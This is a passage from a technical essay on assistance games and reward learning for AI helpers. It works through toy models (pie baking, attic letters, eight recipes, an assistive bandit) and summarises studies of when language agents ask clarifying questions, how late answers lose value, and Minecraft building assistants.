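The formula for the gap gives no reason to expect a difference here, because the tests check every requirement (so p is 1), questions carry no penalty or limit, and the client can answer them all at the start. The agents that could ask at any time could have done as well as the others by asking everything first and then coding. Like the Minecraft assistant that learned to build almost nothing, they had a better policy available and didn't find it. Shah said his own argument for assistance was about optimal agents and left aside how to get one in practice.

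Li and colleagues suggest that answers received mid-task keep overturning the agent's earlier decisions, until it confuses dropped assumptions with current requirements. They also scored the agents' explanations of what the client wanted. Luna's score fell from 71.8 to 59.0 when it could ask during coding, and Flash's from 73.2 to 50.9. These drops fit the suggestion, although they call the support indirect. They didn't repeat the comparison with stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which passed 67 percent of the tasks when it could ask only before coding.

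The agents that had to ask first were also far from the best two-phase policy. On average, the nine models in the main test stopped asking when the client had fully disclosed only 34 to 54 percent of the requirements missing from the request. Luna and Flash would have passed many more tasks if they had learned the rest.

The simulated client is also easier to question than a real one. In the Upwork conversations behind the tasks, about 69 percent of the requirements missing from clients' first messages came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, though Li and colleagues note that the timestamps don't show when the freelancer began coding.

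### How quickly an answer loses its value

Asking on need works only if the robot notices the need before it has done much work on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that if a fraction C of the agent's actions so far depended on the missing information, the answer keeps at most 1 − C of its original value. If it keeps exactly that much, a robot that asks late earns p(v(1 − C) − c) per situation. With c = 1, v = 10 and p = 0.5, this is 4.5 − 5C, compared with 4 for asking first, so waiting is better only if C is below 0.1. With p = 0.1, waiting is better if C is below 0.9. The more likely a situation is, the smaller C must be for waiting to be better.

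Gulati and colleagues then measured how fast an answer loses value. In 84 tasks that were each missing a piece of information, they supplied it when the agent was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the way through. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the experiment isolates the effect of timing from their skill at asking. The scores are the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

The effect was clearest in short tasks in which the agent had to use online tools and didn't know exactly what the user wanted it to produce. Agents scored 0.80 if they knew the goal from the start and 0.40 if they never learned it. Agents that learned it 10 percent of the way through scored 0.78, but at 30 percent the score was 0.50, and from 70 percent onward it was 0.39, no better than never learning it. When the missing information was which data to use, scores fell more slowly, from 0.46 at 10 percent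 to 0.36 at 50 percent, compared with 0.33 for agents that never got it.

In code-repair tasks, late answers kept much more of their value. An agent that learned the goal 90 percent of the way through scored 0.71, compared with 0.46 if it never learned it. These results don't support Gulati and colleagues' general conclusion that information supplied after the halfway point is worse than none. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 30 combinations of task and model.

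A robot loses nothing by asking about a task's overall goal first, because the goal matters every time, and these results suggest that it can lose a lot by waiting. The case for waiting is strongest when the question is about a detail that may never come up and has little effect on earlier work.

Language agents don't yet seem to make this distinction. In another 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues gave three models office tasks with missing information and let them ask a simulated user questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, and its first question came 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the coding agents in Li and colleagues' experiment also delayed their questions when allowed to, that could explain part of their poor results.

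## Answers that come late and actions that cannot be undone

The agents that Gulati and colleagues studied in office tasks could ask questions at any point, but a robot sometimes has nobody to ask. In an example Shah gave on the TalkRL podcast, a robot is baking a pie while Alice is at the office. Apple, blueberry and cherry pies all use the same crust, so the robot makes the crust first. When Alice comes home, it asks her which filling she wants and adds it.

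Shah called this a plan conditional on future feedback. Starting the crust now is worthwhile only because the robot expects to hear the answer before it has to use it. A reward learner can't plan this way, because it stops asking before it acts.

### What the crust is worth

Suppose there are n equally likely fillings and Alice will be home in k steps. The crust takes d ≥ k steps, and the filling takes another f steps. The right pie earns 1, discounted by γ for every step until it is ready. A wrong pie earns nothing, and there is only enough flour for one pie. Asking Alice takes no time.

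The interleaved robot starts the crust at once. Alice is home by the time the crust is ready, so the robot asks her which filling she wants and finishes the right pie at step d + f, for a reward of γ^(d+f). A robot that had known the filling from the start couldn't have finished sooner, so the regret is zero.

The two-phase robot has two options. It can wait for Alice and start the crust after she answers, which earns γ^(k+d+f). Or it can guess a filling and start at once, which earns γ^(d+f)/n on average. Dividing by what the interleaved robot earns gives the share of the optimum that the two-phase robot keeps:

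$$\text{share} = \max\{\gamma^k,\; 1/n\}$$

With γ = 0.95, k = 10 and n = 3, waiting keeps 60% of the reward and guessing keeps 33%, so the robot waits and loses 40%.

| Steps until Alice is home | Share kept with 3 fillings | Share kept with 10 fillings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 60 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

With three fillings, guessing is better when Alice is away for at least 22 steps. With ten fillings, it is better from 45 steps. If the fillings aren't equally likely, the probability of the most likely one replaces 1/n. A robot that is 90 percent sure of apple keeps 0.9 by guessing, so the crust plan hardly matters in that case.

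The two-phase robot loses the useful work it could have done while waiting. If the crust takes only two steps and Alice is away for ten, waiting delays the pie by two steps, and the robot keeps 0.95², or about 0.90, of the optimal value.

A designer could recover the loss by splitting the job. The robot would make the crust as a separate task that needs no questions, and start reward learning for the filling when Alice gets home. This works if the designer notices in advance which steps are shared, which requires thinking about what the robot will learn later and how it will use the answer.

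Starting early can beat waiting even when the early work doesn't suit every filling. In the kitchen with the two letters, a plain crust suited apple, a sweet one suited blueberry and cherry, and the wrong crust took 0.2 off the score. If Alice is away for ten steps, a robot that makes a sweet crust and then asks gets 1 − 0.2/3, or 0.93, of the score of a robot that knew the filling. Even if the wrong crust ruined the pie completely, the robot would get 0.67, still more than the 0.60 from waiting.

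### Dinner at seven

Discounting limits how much the two-phase robot can lose. The interleaved robot can't finish the pie before Alice gets home, so it earns at most γ^k. The two-phase robot earns at least a fraction γ^k of that, so the gap is at most γ^k(1 − γ^k), which is never more than 1/4. A long absence makes the two-phase robot's fraction small, but it also makes the best pie worth little.

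A deadline removes this limit. Suppose dinner is at seven and the pie is worthless afterwards. Alice gets home at six, the crust takes an hour, and the filling takes 45 minutes. The interleaved robot has the crust ready when she arrives and finishes the pie at a quarter to seven. A two-phase robot that waits for her answer finishes at a quarter to eight and earns nothing, so its best option is to guess the filling, which earns 1/n on average. With three fillings it loses two thirds of the reward, and with a hundred it loses 99 percent. As the number of fillings grows, its share of the optimal reward approaches zero.

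A compromise would limit the loss. If the robot can make a mixed-fruit pie that is worth 0.5 whatever Alice wanted, a two-phase robot gets at least half the optimal value, even with a hundred fillings. The loss can be unlimited only if there is a hard deadline and many goals that no single action serves.

### Steps that close off a choice

The robot can't unmake the crust, but making it doesn't rule out anything Alice might want. Irreversible steps were also harmless when the robot had read every letter before it started, because it had nothing left to learn. They can do harm when the robot is still waiting for an answer.

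Sometimes the robot has to act before it can get an answer. Suppose the fruit shop closes at noon and Alice can't be reached until one. If the robot's basket holds only one fruit, it picks the right one a third of the time. Two-phase and interleaved robots do equally well here, so the gap is zero, though the regret is 0.67. Now suppose the robot can carry all three fruits, and each extra one takes 0.1 off the reward. An interleaved robot buys all three, asks Alice at one o'clock, and earns 0.8. A two-phase robot stops learning when it starts shopping, so extra fruit is useless to it. It buys one and earns 0.33. The gap is 0.47, because only the interleaved robot can delay its choice until after the shop closes.

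An option can also expire while the robot waits for an answer. Suppose Alice is at home but takes an hour to answer, and the market will sell its last cherries within that hour. Apples and blueberries are in the cupboard. A robot that asks first can no longer make a cherry pie, so it earns 0.67. A robot that buys the cherries for 0.1 and then asks earns 0.9, so the gap is 0.23. If the cherries cost more than a third of the pie's value, buying them before asking isn't worthwhile, and the gap is zero.

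A planner that commits to one goal too early can make other goals unreachable. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of helping a person whose goal is uncertain. One method draws a goal at random from the assistant's belief and follows the best plan for it. The other takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals. When the most efficient plan for the most likely goal would have made another likely goal unreachable, the second method kept both reachable, and the first was less safe.

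The second method, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will end after one step. This assumption could keep a robot waiting forever, but it is useful here because a planner that expects to know the goal soon fully values keeping that goal reachable.

The third danger is that, before it can ask the question that matters, the robot takes a step that it doesn't have to take. Suppose that at breakfast the robot asks Alice everything it can think of, and she leaves for work. While clearing the attic, it finds a box of old letters that neither of them knew about. Throwing the box out earns 1 if the letters mean nothing to her and −2 if they matter. The robot thinks there is a 0.2 chance that they matter.

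For a two-phase robot, throwing the box out has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and leaving it has a value of 0, so the robot throws it out. An interleaved robot leaves the box until Alice gets home, asks her, and throws it out only if she doesn't want the letters. If the delay reduces the value of a clear attic from 1 to 0.95, the interleaved robot gets 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 on average, which is 0.36 more than the two-phase robot. The two-phase robot can also be too cautious. If the chance that the letters matter were 0.4, throwing them out would have an expected value of −0.2, so the two-phase robot would leave the box in the attic for good and get 0, while the interleaved robot would get 0.57 on average.

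Now suppose the dustmen don't come until morning. The interleaved robot can put the box in the bin at once and fetch it back if Alice objects, which raises its reward from 0.76 to 0.8. The two-phase robot still earns 0.4, because it has stopped listening by the time she objects and so never learns that it should fetch the box back.

The interleaved robot gains what economists call quasi-option value by leaving the box alone. In its account of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action, and credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, both in 1974. Leaving out the small loss from delay, a robot earns 0.8 if it waits and then asks, and 0.4 if it waits and then decides without asking, so the quasi-option value is 0.4.

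Arrow and Fisher considered information that arrives with time, whatever the decision maker does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning and notes that the possibility of such learning strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible development. The robot in the attic can learn this way, because Alice comes home in the evening whether or not it has thrown out the box. If the robot could find out whether she cared only by throwing the box out, it would learn nothing by waiting, and this reason for delay would not apply.

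### Asking just before the dangerous step

A robot that learns by trial and error has a harder time with irreversible actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell which is which until it has chosen. No way of learning from experience can guarantee a good result, because the agent can't undo its first choice.

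Most guarantees in learning theory avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error or by periodically resetting it to the start. Some avoid it less openly, by judging the agent only on how well it does from the state it has reached. An agent that has chosen Hell counts as successful by that measure, because all its actions are now equally good.

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor instead. Before each step, the agent measures how similar its situation is to earlier ones. It relies on what it learned in those situations if they are close, and otherwise asks the mentor, who shows it the action she would take. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's regret relative to the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so over a long enough run it does nearly as well as the mentor per step and rarely asks.

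A first phase of questions would not help this agent. Two earlier papers gave similar guarantees for agents with outside help, but they assumed a finite number of situations, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, so the agent can't list its questions in advance. It can still recognise an unfamiliar situation when it meets one and ask before it does anything irreversible.

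Unlike in an assistance problem, the agent here doesn't know how the world works, and it copies the mentor's actions without working out what she wants. The guarantee also improves very slowly with time. The bound on regret grows with the number of steps raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n here is the number of dimensions along which situations can differ. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on average regret per step takes about four million times as many steps.

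### Work that can be redone

In most jobs, the robot can correct a mistake, but it has to redo some of the work. In some of Gulati and colleagues' code-repair tasks, the missing information was a rule that the solution had to respect. Agents that learned the rule 10 percent of the way through scored 0.81, the same as agents that had it from the start. Agents that learned it 90 percent of the way through scored 0.68, and those that never learned it scored 0.56. Because code can be rewritten, learning the rule that late still gave about half the benefit of having it from the start.

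Gulati and colleagues also counted wasted actions, meaning those an agent took before the answer arrived and that agents with complete instructions didn't take. Agents wasted more actions when the answer came later. Gulati and colleagues regard this count as an upper limit on the waste, because some of these actions, such as looking through a database, may have taught the agent something.

The actions left after this subtraction are like the pie crust, work that the agent would have done whatever the answer. In these experiments, the information arrived unannounced, in a "by the way" message, so the agents had no reason to do the shared work first. The results therefore show how useful a late answer is to an agent that wasn't expecting one. An agent that knew it would hear from the user halfway through could arrange its work to lose less.

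### Help that Alice can ignore

In some jobs a wrong guess does almost no damage. Suppose Alice is carrying boxes through a building and the robot goes ahead to open doors. If it opens the right one, it saves her some effort. If it opens the wrong one, she opens the right one herself and is no worse off than if she had been alone.

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) models such jobs as "helper action problems". For each action Alice might take next, the robot has a matching way to help, and at each step it offers one. If the matching action is one that Alice considers good for her goal, she takes it and the robot earns a bonus of 1. Otherwise she ignores the offer and does something else that suits her goal, and the robot earns nothing. The offer has no other effect on the world.

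The model assumes that Alice manages well without help, always accepts help that suits her, and is never harmed by unsuitable help. A helper that knew her goal would earn a bonus at every step. Any other helper's regret is therefore the number of its offers that she turns down.

Fern and Tadepalli study a simple helper that keeps a list of the goals still possible given what Alice has done, with their original probabilities. At each step, it adds up the probabilities of the listed goals that each offer would suit and makes the offer with the largest total. It is short-sighted because it considers only whether Alice will accept the current offer, not what it might learn from her reply.

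They prove that, in every helper action problem, the expected regret of this helper is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the robot is at the start:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \;\le\; \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,\log_2\frac{1}{P(\theta)}$$

The proof shows that every refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose the remaining goals have total probability W, and the robot's offer suits goals with total probability x. Alice turns the offer down and does something else.

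1. Only goals that her action suits and the robot's offer doesn't suit can stay on the list.
2. If x is less than W/2, then the goals that her action suits have a total of at most x, because the robot made the offer with the largest total. What stays on the list is therefore less than W/2.
3. If x is at least W/2, the refusal strikes out all of x, so at most W/2 stays.
4. After r refusals, the goals on the list therefore have a total probability of at most 2^(−r). Alice's true goal is always on the list, so its own probability can't be larger than that. This means that r is at most log₂(1/P(θ)).
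5. Averaging this limit over the possible goals gives the entropy.

With eight equally likely goals, each has a probability of 1/8, so Alice can turn down at most three offers, whichever goal she has. This limit equals the entropy, 3 bits, and doesn't depend on how long the job lasts. The short-sighted helper earns at least 17 of the 20 available bonuses in a 20-step job, and at least 1,997 of 2,000 in a 2,000-step job.

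### Eight recipes

To compare this helper with a robot that asks first, suppose Alice is cooking one of eight equally likely recipes, each with 20 steps. At every step, four of the recipes call for one ingredient and the other four call for another. Her choices in the first three steps identify the recipe, and any two recipes call for different ingredients in at least eight steps.

Each of the short-sighted helper's offers has an even chance of being right. Whether or not Alice accepts, her answer halves the number of possible recipes, from eight to four, then two, then one, so the helper loses 1.5 bonuses on average over three offers. Fern and Tadepalli use a similar example, a tree with the goals at the tips of its branches, to show that in some problems no helper can keep its expected regret below half the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals, which is 1.5 for eight goals. They leave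 open how far the true limit lies above this bound.

A robot that asks first needs three yes/no questions to pick out one recipe of eight. In general, the average number of yes/no questions needed to identify the goal is at least the entropy. The helper's expected number of refusals is therefore never more than the number of questions needed to identify the goal first. If each question reduces the reward by at least one bonus, helping at once is at least as good as identifying the goal first.

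If the penalty per question is lower than that, the comparison can reverse. The table gives the average number of bonuses lost when the penalty is 0.2 per question. The last column differs only in that the robot tips the ingredient straight into the bowl, where a wrong one ruins the dish and ends the job.

| What the robot does | Loss if Alice can ignore a wrong offer | Loss if a wrong ingredient ruins the dish |
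|---|---|---|
| Guesses a recipe and sticks to it | 10 | 17 |
| Helps at once, short-sightedly | 1.5 | 17 |
| Watches three steps, then helps | 3 | 3 |
| Asks three questions, then helps | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When a question costs 0.2, asking first beats the short-sighted helper even if wrong offers do no harm. An offer at even odds loses 0.5 on average, and Alice's reaction to it is as informative as an answer, so a robot that could both ask and offer would ask only if a question cost less than 0.5. Below that cost, the best robot asks about all three choices, and a robot that asks first does equally well. Above it, the best robot makes offers and loses 1.5 on average, while the best two-phase robot still has to ask or watch and loses three times the cost of a question or 3, whichever is smaller. The gap between them is therefore at most 1.5 bonuses out of 20.

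When a wrong ingredient ruins the dish, the short-sighted helper gets past the third step only one time in eight and earns 3 bonuses on average. The best robot of any kind asks instead of guessing if the penalty for a question is less than 1, and otherwise stands aside for three steps to see what Alice does. Both are two-phase policies, so the gap is zero whatever the penalty. If the penalty is high, making the error irreversible doubles the best robot's regret, from 1.5 to 3, and removes the advantage of interleaving. The pie crust example gave the opposite result because the robot there could do something useful that was safe under every goal, whereas the two ingredients in this kitchen suit different recipes from the start.

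### How far the bound reaches

The bound still holds, with a larger constant, if refusing an offer slightly annoys Alice. If each refusal also lowers her reward by e, the helper loses at most 1 + e per refusal, so its expected regret is at most (1 + e) times the entropy. With e = 0.5 and eight equally likely goals, the bound is 4.5. If bonuses vary in size, Fern and colleagues multiply the bound by the largest one. A ruined dish corresponds to a very large e, which makes the bound nearly useless.

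The robot's prior also affects the limit on its regret. Suppose the eight recipes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. The entropy is then 2 bits, so a robot that knows these probabilities has an expected regret of at most 2. If it wrongly treats all eight as equally likely, the limit is 3, which Fern and Tadepalli show is also the most it can lose on any single occasion. If the recipes are in fact equally likely and the robot uses the uneven probabilities, the limit on its expected regret rises to 4.25, because it may keep favouring the recipes it thinks likely through several refusals. A robot that doesn't know Alice's habits therefore loses little by treating all the recipes as equally likely.

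This simple rule does surprisingly well, given that finding the best possible helper is PSPACE-complete even in this restricted model. Fern and colleagues prove that the short-sighted helper is the best one when Alice has only one good action at each step for each goal, as in the eight recipes. They also tested assistants that used similar short-sighted rules on more general problems, where a helper's action could have other effects. Searching further ahead improved the assistants' performance slightly but took much more computation.

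The bound is useful only if the job is long compared with the entropy. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained faced more than 10^400 possible houses. If they were all equally likely, the entropy would be over 1,300 bits, but a player building alone places or breaks only about 200 blocks. A limit of 1,300 refused offers doesn't constrain a job that short. In such a game, the helper has to earn its reward from parts of the house it can predict while most of the house is still unknown.

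## Learning from the person while working

In the last of Shah's examples on TalkRL, the robot asks no questions. It starts with something obviously useful in the kitchen, putting the dirty dishes in the dishwasher. Meanwhile, Alice collects the ingredients for a pie. The robot sees this and gets out the mixing bowl and egg beater for her.

Shah said that a reward learner could use the same evidence only on a later occasion. It would watch Alice make an entire cake, then help her with the next one. She gets no help with the first cake, and if she wants something different the second time, the robot has learned the wrong thing. An assistant can learn and help with the same cake, as long as it knows enough about kitchens and what Alice is likely to want.

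### Evidence that arrives during the work

An informative action is a physical action, by the robot or the person, whose result gives the robot evidence about θ. An action a is informative when the probability P(o | a, θ) of the robot's next observation o differs between values of θ that the robot still thinks possible. Alice's trip to the flour bin is informative if someone making a stew would have been less likely to go there. The robot can also learn by putting the mixing bowl on the counter and seeing whether Alice uses it or pushes it aside. The short-sighted helper that Fern and Tadepalli studied learned in this way, ruling out goals whenever Alice turned down an offer.

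Alice's movements give the robot evidence about her goals with no extra effort from her, because she would have fetched the flour anyway. But most of this evidence arrives after the work has begun, when a two-phase robot can't use it. Such a robot leaves the dishes in the sink while it watches, and once it starts on them, seeing Alice fetch the flour can't change what it does. Ignoring the later evidence is harmless only if Alice's earlier answers already contained everything her movements reveal, or if it wouldn't have changed any decision.

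A robot can learn some of what a person wants before anyone acts. Shah described earlier work in which a robot learns from the state in which it finds the world. If vases stand unbroken on tables, although it would be easy to knock them over, somebody probably wants them intact. The robot can infer this only if it knows that a broken vase is hard to put back together. The interviewer objected that a dining room might contain dirty dishes, which nobody wants. Shah answered that a robot that could see the whole world would notice the trucks and cargo ships that carry food to people, and would infer from that effort that people care about not going hungry. A two-phase robot can use this kind of evidence as well as any other robot, since it can look around before it starts.

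### Ten steps in the kitchen

Suppose Alice and a robot work on a ten-step job. At each step Alice moves first, then the robot acts. With probability 0.3, Alice's move shows the robot exactly what she is making. The robot gets a reward of 1 for help that matches her goal, 0.5 for neutral help such as clearing dishes, and 0 for standing idle and watching. Guessing her goal blindly also gives 0 on average, because a guess is as likely to get in her way as to help.

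The interleaved robot clears dishes until it knows the goal, then switches to matching help. After t moves, the probability that it still doesn't know is 0.7^t, so its expected reward is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}\left(1 - 0.5\times 0.7^{t}\right) \approx 8.87$$

A robot that knew the goal from the start would earn 10.

A two-phase robot that decides in advance to watch n moves stands idle for the first n − 1 steps and acts for the remaining 11 − n. Its expected reward is (11 − n)(1 − 0.5 × 0.7^n). That is 6.50 for one move, 6.80 for two and 6.63 for three, so it should watch two.

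A more flexible two-phase robot watches until the goal is clear, but stops watching if this takes too long. Watching for one more step loses 0.5 now, but with probability 0.3 the robot earns an extra 0.5 on each later step. This is worthwhile only if 0.3 times the number of later steps is more than 1, so there must be at least four. If the goal is still unclear after the seventh move, the robot should therefore clear dishes for the last four steps. Its expected reward is 7.78, and the gap is 1.09.

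Nearly all of that gap, 1.03, comes from the dishes the robot leaves in the sink while it watches. Only 0.06 comes from ignoring Alice after the seventh move. A designer might therefore let the robot clear dishes during its first phase. If it did so until it had learned the goal, it would earn 8.87, but it would be the interleaved robot that Shah described.

The gap depends on how readily Alice gives her goal away.

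| Chance that a move reveals the goal | Watch for a fixed time, then act | Watch until clear or give up, then act | Work while watching | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 6.19 | 0.94 |
| 0.15 | 5.75 | 5.99 | 7.72 | 1.74 |
| 0.3 | 6.80 | 7.78 | 8.87 | 1.09 |
| 0.6 | 8.28 | 9.33 | 9.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If Alice's first move always reveals the goal, all three robots help her from the first step. If her moves almost never reveal it, all three mostly clear dishes. Working while watching matters most when she is likely to reveal the goal eventually but not soon.

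Learning while working also matters less if Alice will answer a question. Suppose asking a question reduces the reward by c. A robot that can ask should wait for Alice's first move, which it can watch without losing a step, and ask only if it is still unsure. It then earns 10 − 0.7c. If c is less than 1.62, this is the best policy for any robot, and since it is two-phase, the gap is zero. If c is higher, the interleaved robot stops asking and relies on what Alice does. The two-phase robot has no good substitute for asking, so it keeps asking until c reaches 3.18, when the gap has grown to 1.09.

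*NOPA* introduced Online Watch-And-Help, a household simulation in which a simulated resident sets a table, fills a dishwasher, stocks a fridge, prepares a meal or gets snacks. The helper isn't told which job is under way and can't see the whole apartment at once. As it helps, it has to infer which objects the resident needs, how many, and where they should go. *MindZero* (2026) uses the same simulation and updates its guess about the goal after each new observation. *NOPA* compares helpers by how much they speed up the job. This shows which helper is better, but it measures the gap between learning first and learning while working only if one of the helpers stops learning when it starts to work.

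### When Alice doesn't know either

So far, Alice has known what she wanted. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who is still learning what they want, such as someone trying different ways to organise a desk. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines.

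Suppose there are four kinds of pie that Alice has never tasted. Each round has three parts:

1. Alice suggests a pie, based on the ones she has eaten so far.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and serves a pie, which may be a different one.
3. Alice eats it and finds out whether she likes it. The robot sees which pie she ate but not how much she enjoyed it.

Here θ is how often Alice would enjoy each pie. She and the robot can't learn anything about θ until one of them acts, because she hasn't tasted any pies. If the robot questioned her before the first round, her answers would be equally likely whatever θ was, so Bayes' rule would leave its belief unchanged. In terms of the sealed envelopes, Alice can't write her letters in advance, because what she would write depends on which pies the robot has served.

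Chan and colleagues ran experiments with four options and 50 rounds. Each option's chance of success was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On average, a robot that learned nothing would succeed half the time, while the best of the four options would succeed 80 percent of the time, so the robot's regret over 50 rounds would be 15.

### What the robot needs from her

The easy case is a person who already knows which pie is best and sometimes suggests another by mistake. The robot can serve whatever she has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long they go on:

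$$\sum_{i \neq *} \frac{\mu_* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_*} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

Here μ is the average reward of a pie, f is how often she suggests it, and the star marks the best pie. If she suggests the better of two pies seven times in ten, and the other has an average reward 0.2 lower, the limit is 2.4.

The same rule can fail if Alice is still learning what she likes. In an invented example, she knows she enjoys apple pie six times in ten, but she has never tried quince, which she would enjoy nine times in ten. She suggests quince first, then always suggests whichever has the better average so far. If the first quince pie disappoints her, quince's average is 0 and she switches to apple. A robot that treats her suggestions as settled preferences soon serves apple every time, so she never gets another chance to change her mind and loses 0.3 per pie on average from then on. This happens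 at least one time in ten.

A robot that knows Alice is still learning which pie she likes best would serve quince again now and then, whatever she suggested. Chan and colleagues show that this kind of help succeeds if Alice suggests the pie with the best average so far more often than any other, even if she sometimes makes mistakes. The robot keeps returning to every pie, but less and less often, and otherwise serves her most frequent suggestion, which smooths out her mistakes. Her averages approach the true values, her most frequent suggestion becomes the best pie, and the average regret per round falls to zero.

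They also give a necessary condition. The robot learns about the rewards only through Alice's suggestions, so these have to carry enough information to pick out the best option. Suppose there are N options, each equally likely to be the best, and the robot chooses wrongly with probability at most f. Identifying the best option takes log₂ N bits. A robot that is wrong that rarely can have at most 1 + f log₂ N bits of uncertainty left, so her suggestions must have supplied at least

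$$(1 - f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits. With four pies and an error rate of 10 percent, that is 0.8 bits. With 1,024 pies, it is 8.

### Why a good learner can be hard to help

The second condition is about what Alice's suggestions reveal, and a person can choose well for herself while revealing little. Chan and colleagues compare several ways she might choose. In one, called win-stay-lose-shift, she suggests the last pie again if she enjoyed it and otherwise suggests one of the others at random. This is a poor way to choose alone, because she abandons the best pie every time it disappoints her and keeps eating worse ones for a fixed share of the time.

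But a robot that knows this rule can tell whether she enjoyed the last pie, because she suggests it again if she did and another if she didn't. The robot therefore learns as much as if it observed her enjoyment directly, and can follow the best possible strategy for an ordinary bandit. No person who followed a different rule could do better with a robot's help.

By contrast, someone who uses Thompson sampling picks each pie with the probability that it is the best, given everything she has tasted. She learns steadily on her own, but the robot can't tell whether she suggested blueberry because she likes it or because she was exploring.

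To test this, Chan and colleagues trained a robot for each kind of learner and measured how much its help changed the total reward over 50 rounds. They also scored how well an observer could infer the true rewards from five of the person's choices, with zero meaning the observer had learned nothing.

| How Alice chooses | Change in reward with help | Inference from five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | 0.95 |
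| Upper-credible-limit rule, with noise | +2.43 | 0.03 |
| Best average so far, but a random pie one time in ten | +2.13 | 0.49 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | 0.02 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal rule | −0.71 | 0.94 |

The middle column depends on both how much Alice reveals and how much room she leaves for improvement. With the Gittins index, she lost only 3.2 alone, so help could add almost nothing. The trained robot slightly increased the loss, though it could have avoided this by copying her suggestions. With win-stay-lose-shift, she and the robot lost 3.5 together, close to the best learner's result. Across twelve learners, those whose choices carried more information about the best option lost less with help (correlation −0.82).

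These experiments compare Alice with and without help, so they don't measure the gap, but a separate calculation gives an idea of it. Suppose Alice uses win-stay-lose-shift, and count the tasting as a first phase. A robot that serves every pie equally often, then picks a winner and ignores her suggestions, does best by serving each pie three times and the winner for the remaining 38 rounds. Its expected regret is 6.5, compared with 3.5 for the trained robot, which could keep learning. A two-phase robot that stopped serving a pie as soon as it looked hopeless would come closer to the trained robot.

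In one variant, the robot goes first in each round and either serves a pie itself or lets Alice choose one, so it sees her choice only if it gives up its own turn. The trained robots first served all the pies so that Alice could taste them, then let her choose for a while, and finally served the one she seemed to prefer. This is close to learning first and acting second, but the learning depends on the robot having served the pies beforehand. If it watched Alice first, she would be choosing without having tasted any of them.

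Chan later reviewed the work in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He still thinks it is obvious that people often discover their preferences only through experience, and he regards the result in which the robot keeps Alice from learning as the paper's main contribution. The paper calls its win-stay-lose-shift result surprising, but he now finds it pretty obvious. His main criticism is that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. Each option is always available and nothing carries over from one round to the next, so the robot can't help by, for example, preparing a pie crust or clearing dishes. He adds that training a neural network on the whole problem avoided the question of how a practical algorithm should model someone who is learning, and that even a toy experiment with real people would have strengthened the paper.

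### Building a house that only the player can see

The Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues designed is much larger, and its player knows exactly what she wants. She sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant can't see the blueprint or ask about it, so it learns about the house only by watching her play. They build in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high, with ten types of block, counting air. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1, and each incorrect one earns −1. The final decorations require a lot of knowledge of the house, but some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require little, so the assistant can do them early on, like the dishes in Shah's kitchen.

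The assistant's neural network reads the history of the game and makes four predictions:

- which type of block belongs at each location in the finished house;
- what the player will do next;
- how much reward is still to come;
- which action the assistant should take.

During training, the assistant chooses its actions by simulating possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulated step, it picks an action for itself, samples the player's reply from its own predictions, and adds both to the history. It then uses the longer history to update its prediction of the house. Because the simulated player's moves can change this prediction, the assistant's plans take account of what it may learn later. QMDP, by contrast, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after one step. After training, the assistant did just as well without the search, building 27.3 percent of the house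 compared with 27.0 percent, so the network had apparently learned to choose actions about as well on its own.

Laidlaw and colleagues report that when one human player dug the outline of a foundation, the assistant dug out the inside. When a player began a roof, the assistant worked out its shape and finished it while she built another part of the house. Once, the assistant built the walls one block too tall. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant broke the rest.

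### What the Minecraft comparisons measure

For their main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained two other assistants in ways that resemble how companies train AI systems. The first learned to predict a player's moves without seeing the blueprint, and it acted when it was confident about the next move, much as an autocomplete tool does. They made the second by training the first further to imitate an expert human helper. They tested all three assistants with the same simulated player, which combined imitation of real players with planning.

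| Assistant | Share of the house the assistant built | Player's building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the player's moves | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates a human helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The imitating assistant had little data to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded only 18 sessions with five people, and the expert helped in half of them. They partly made up for this by trying 540 combinations of training settings.

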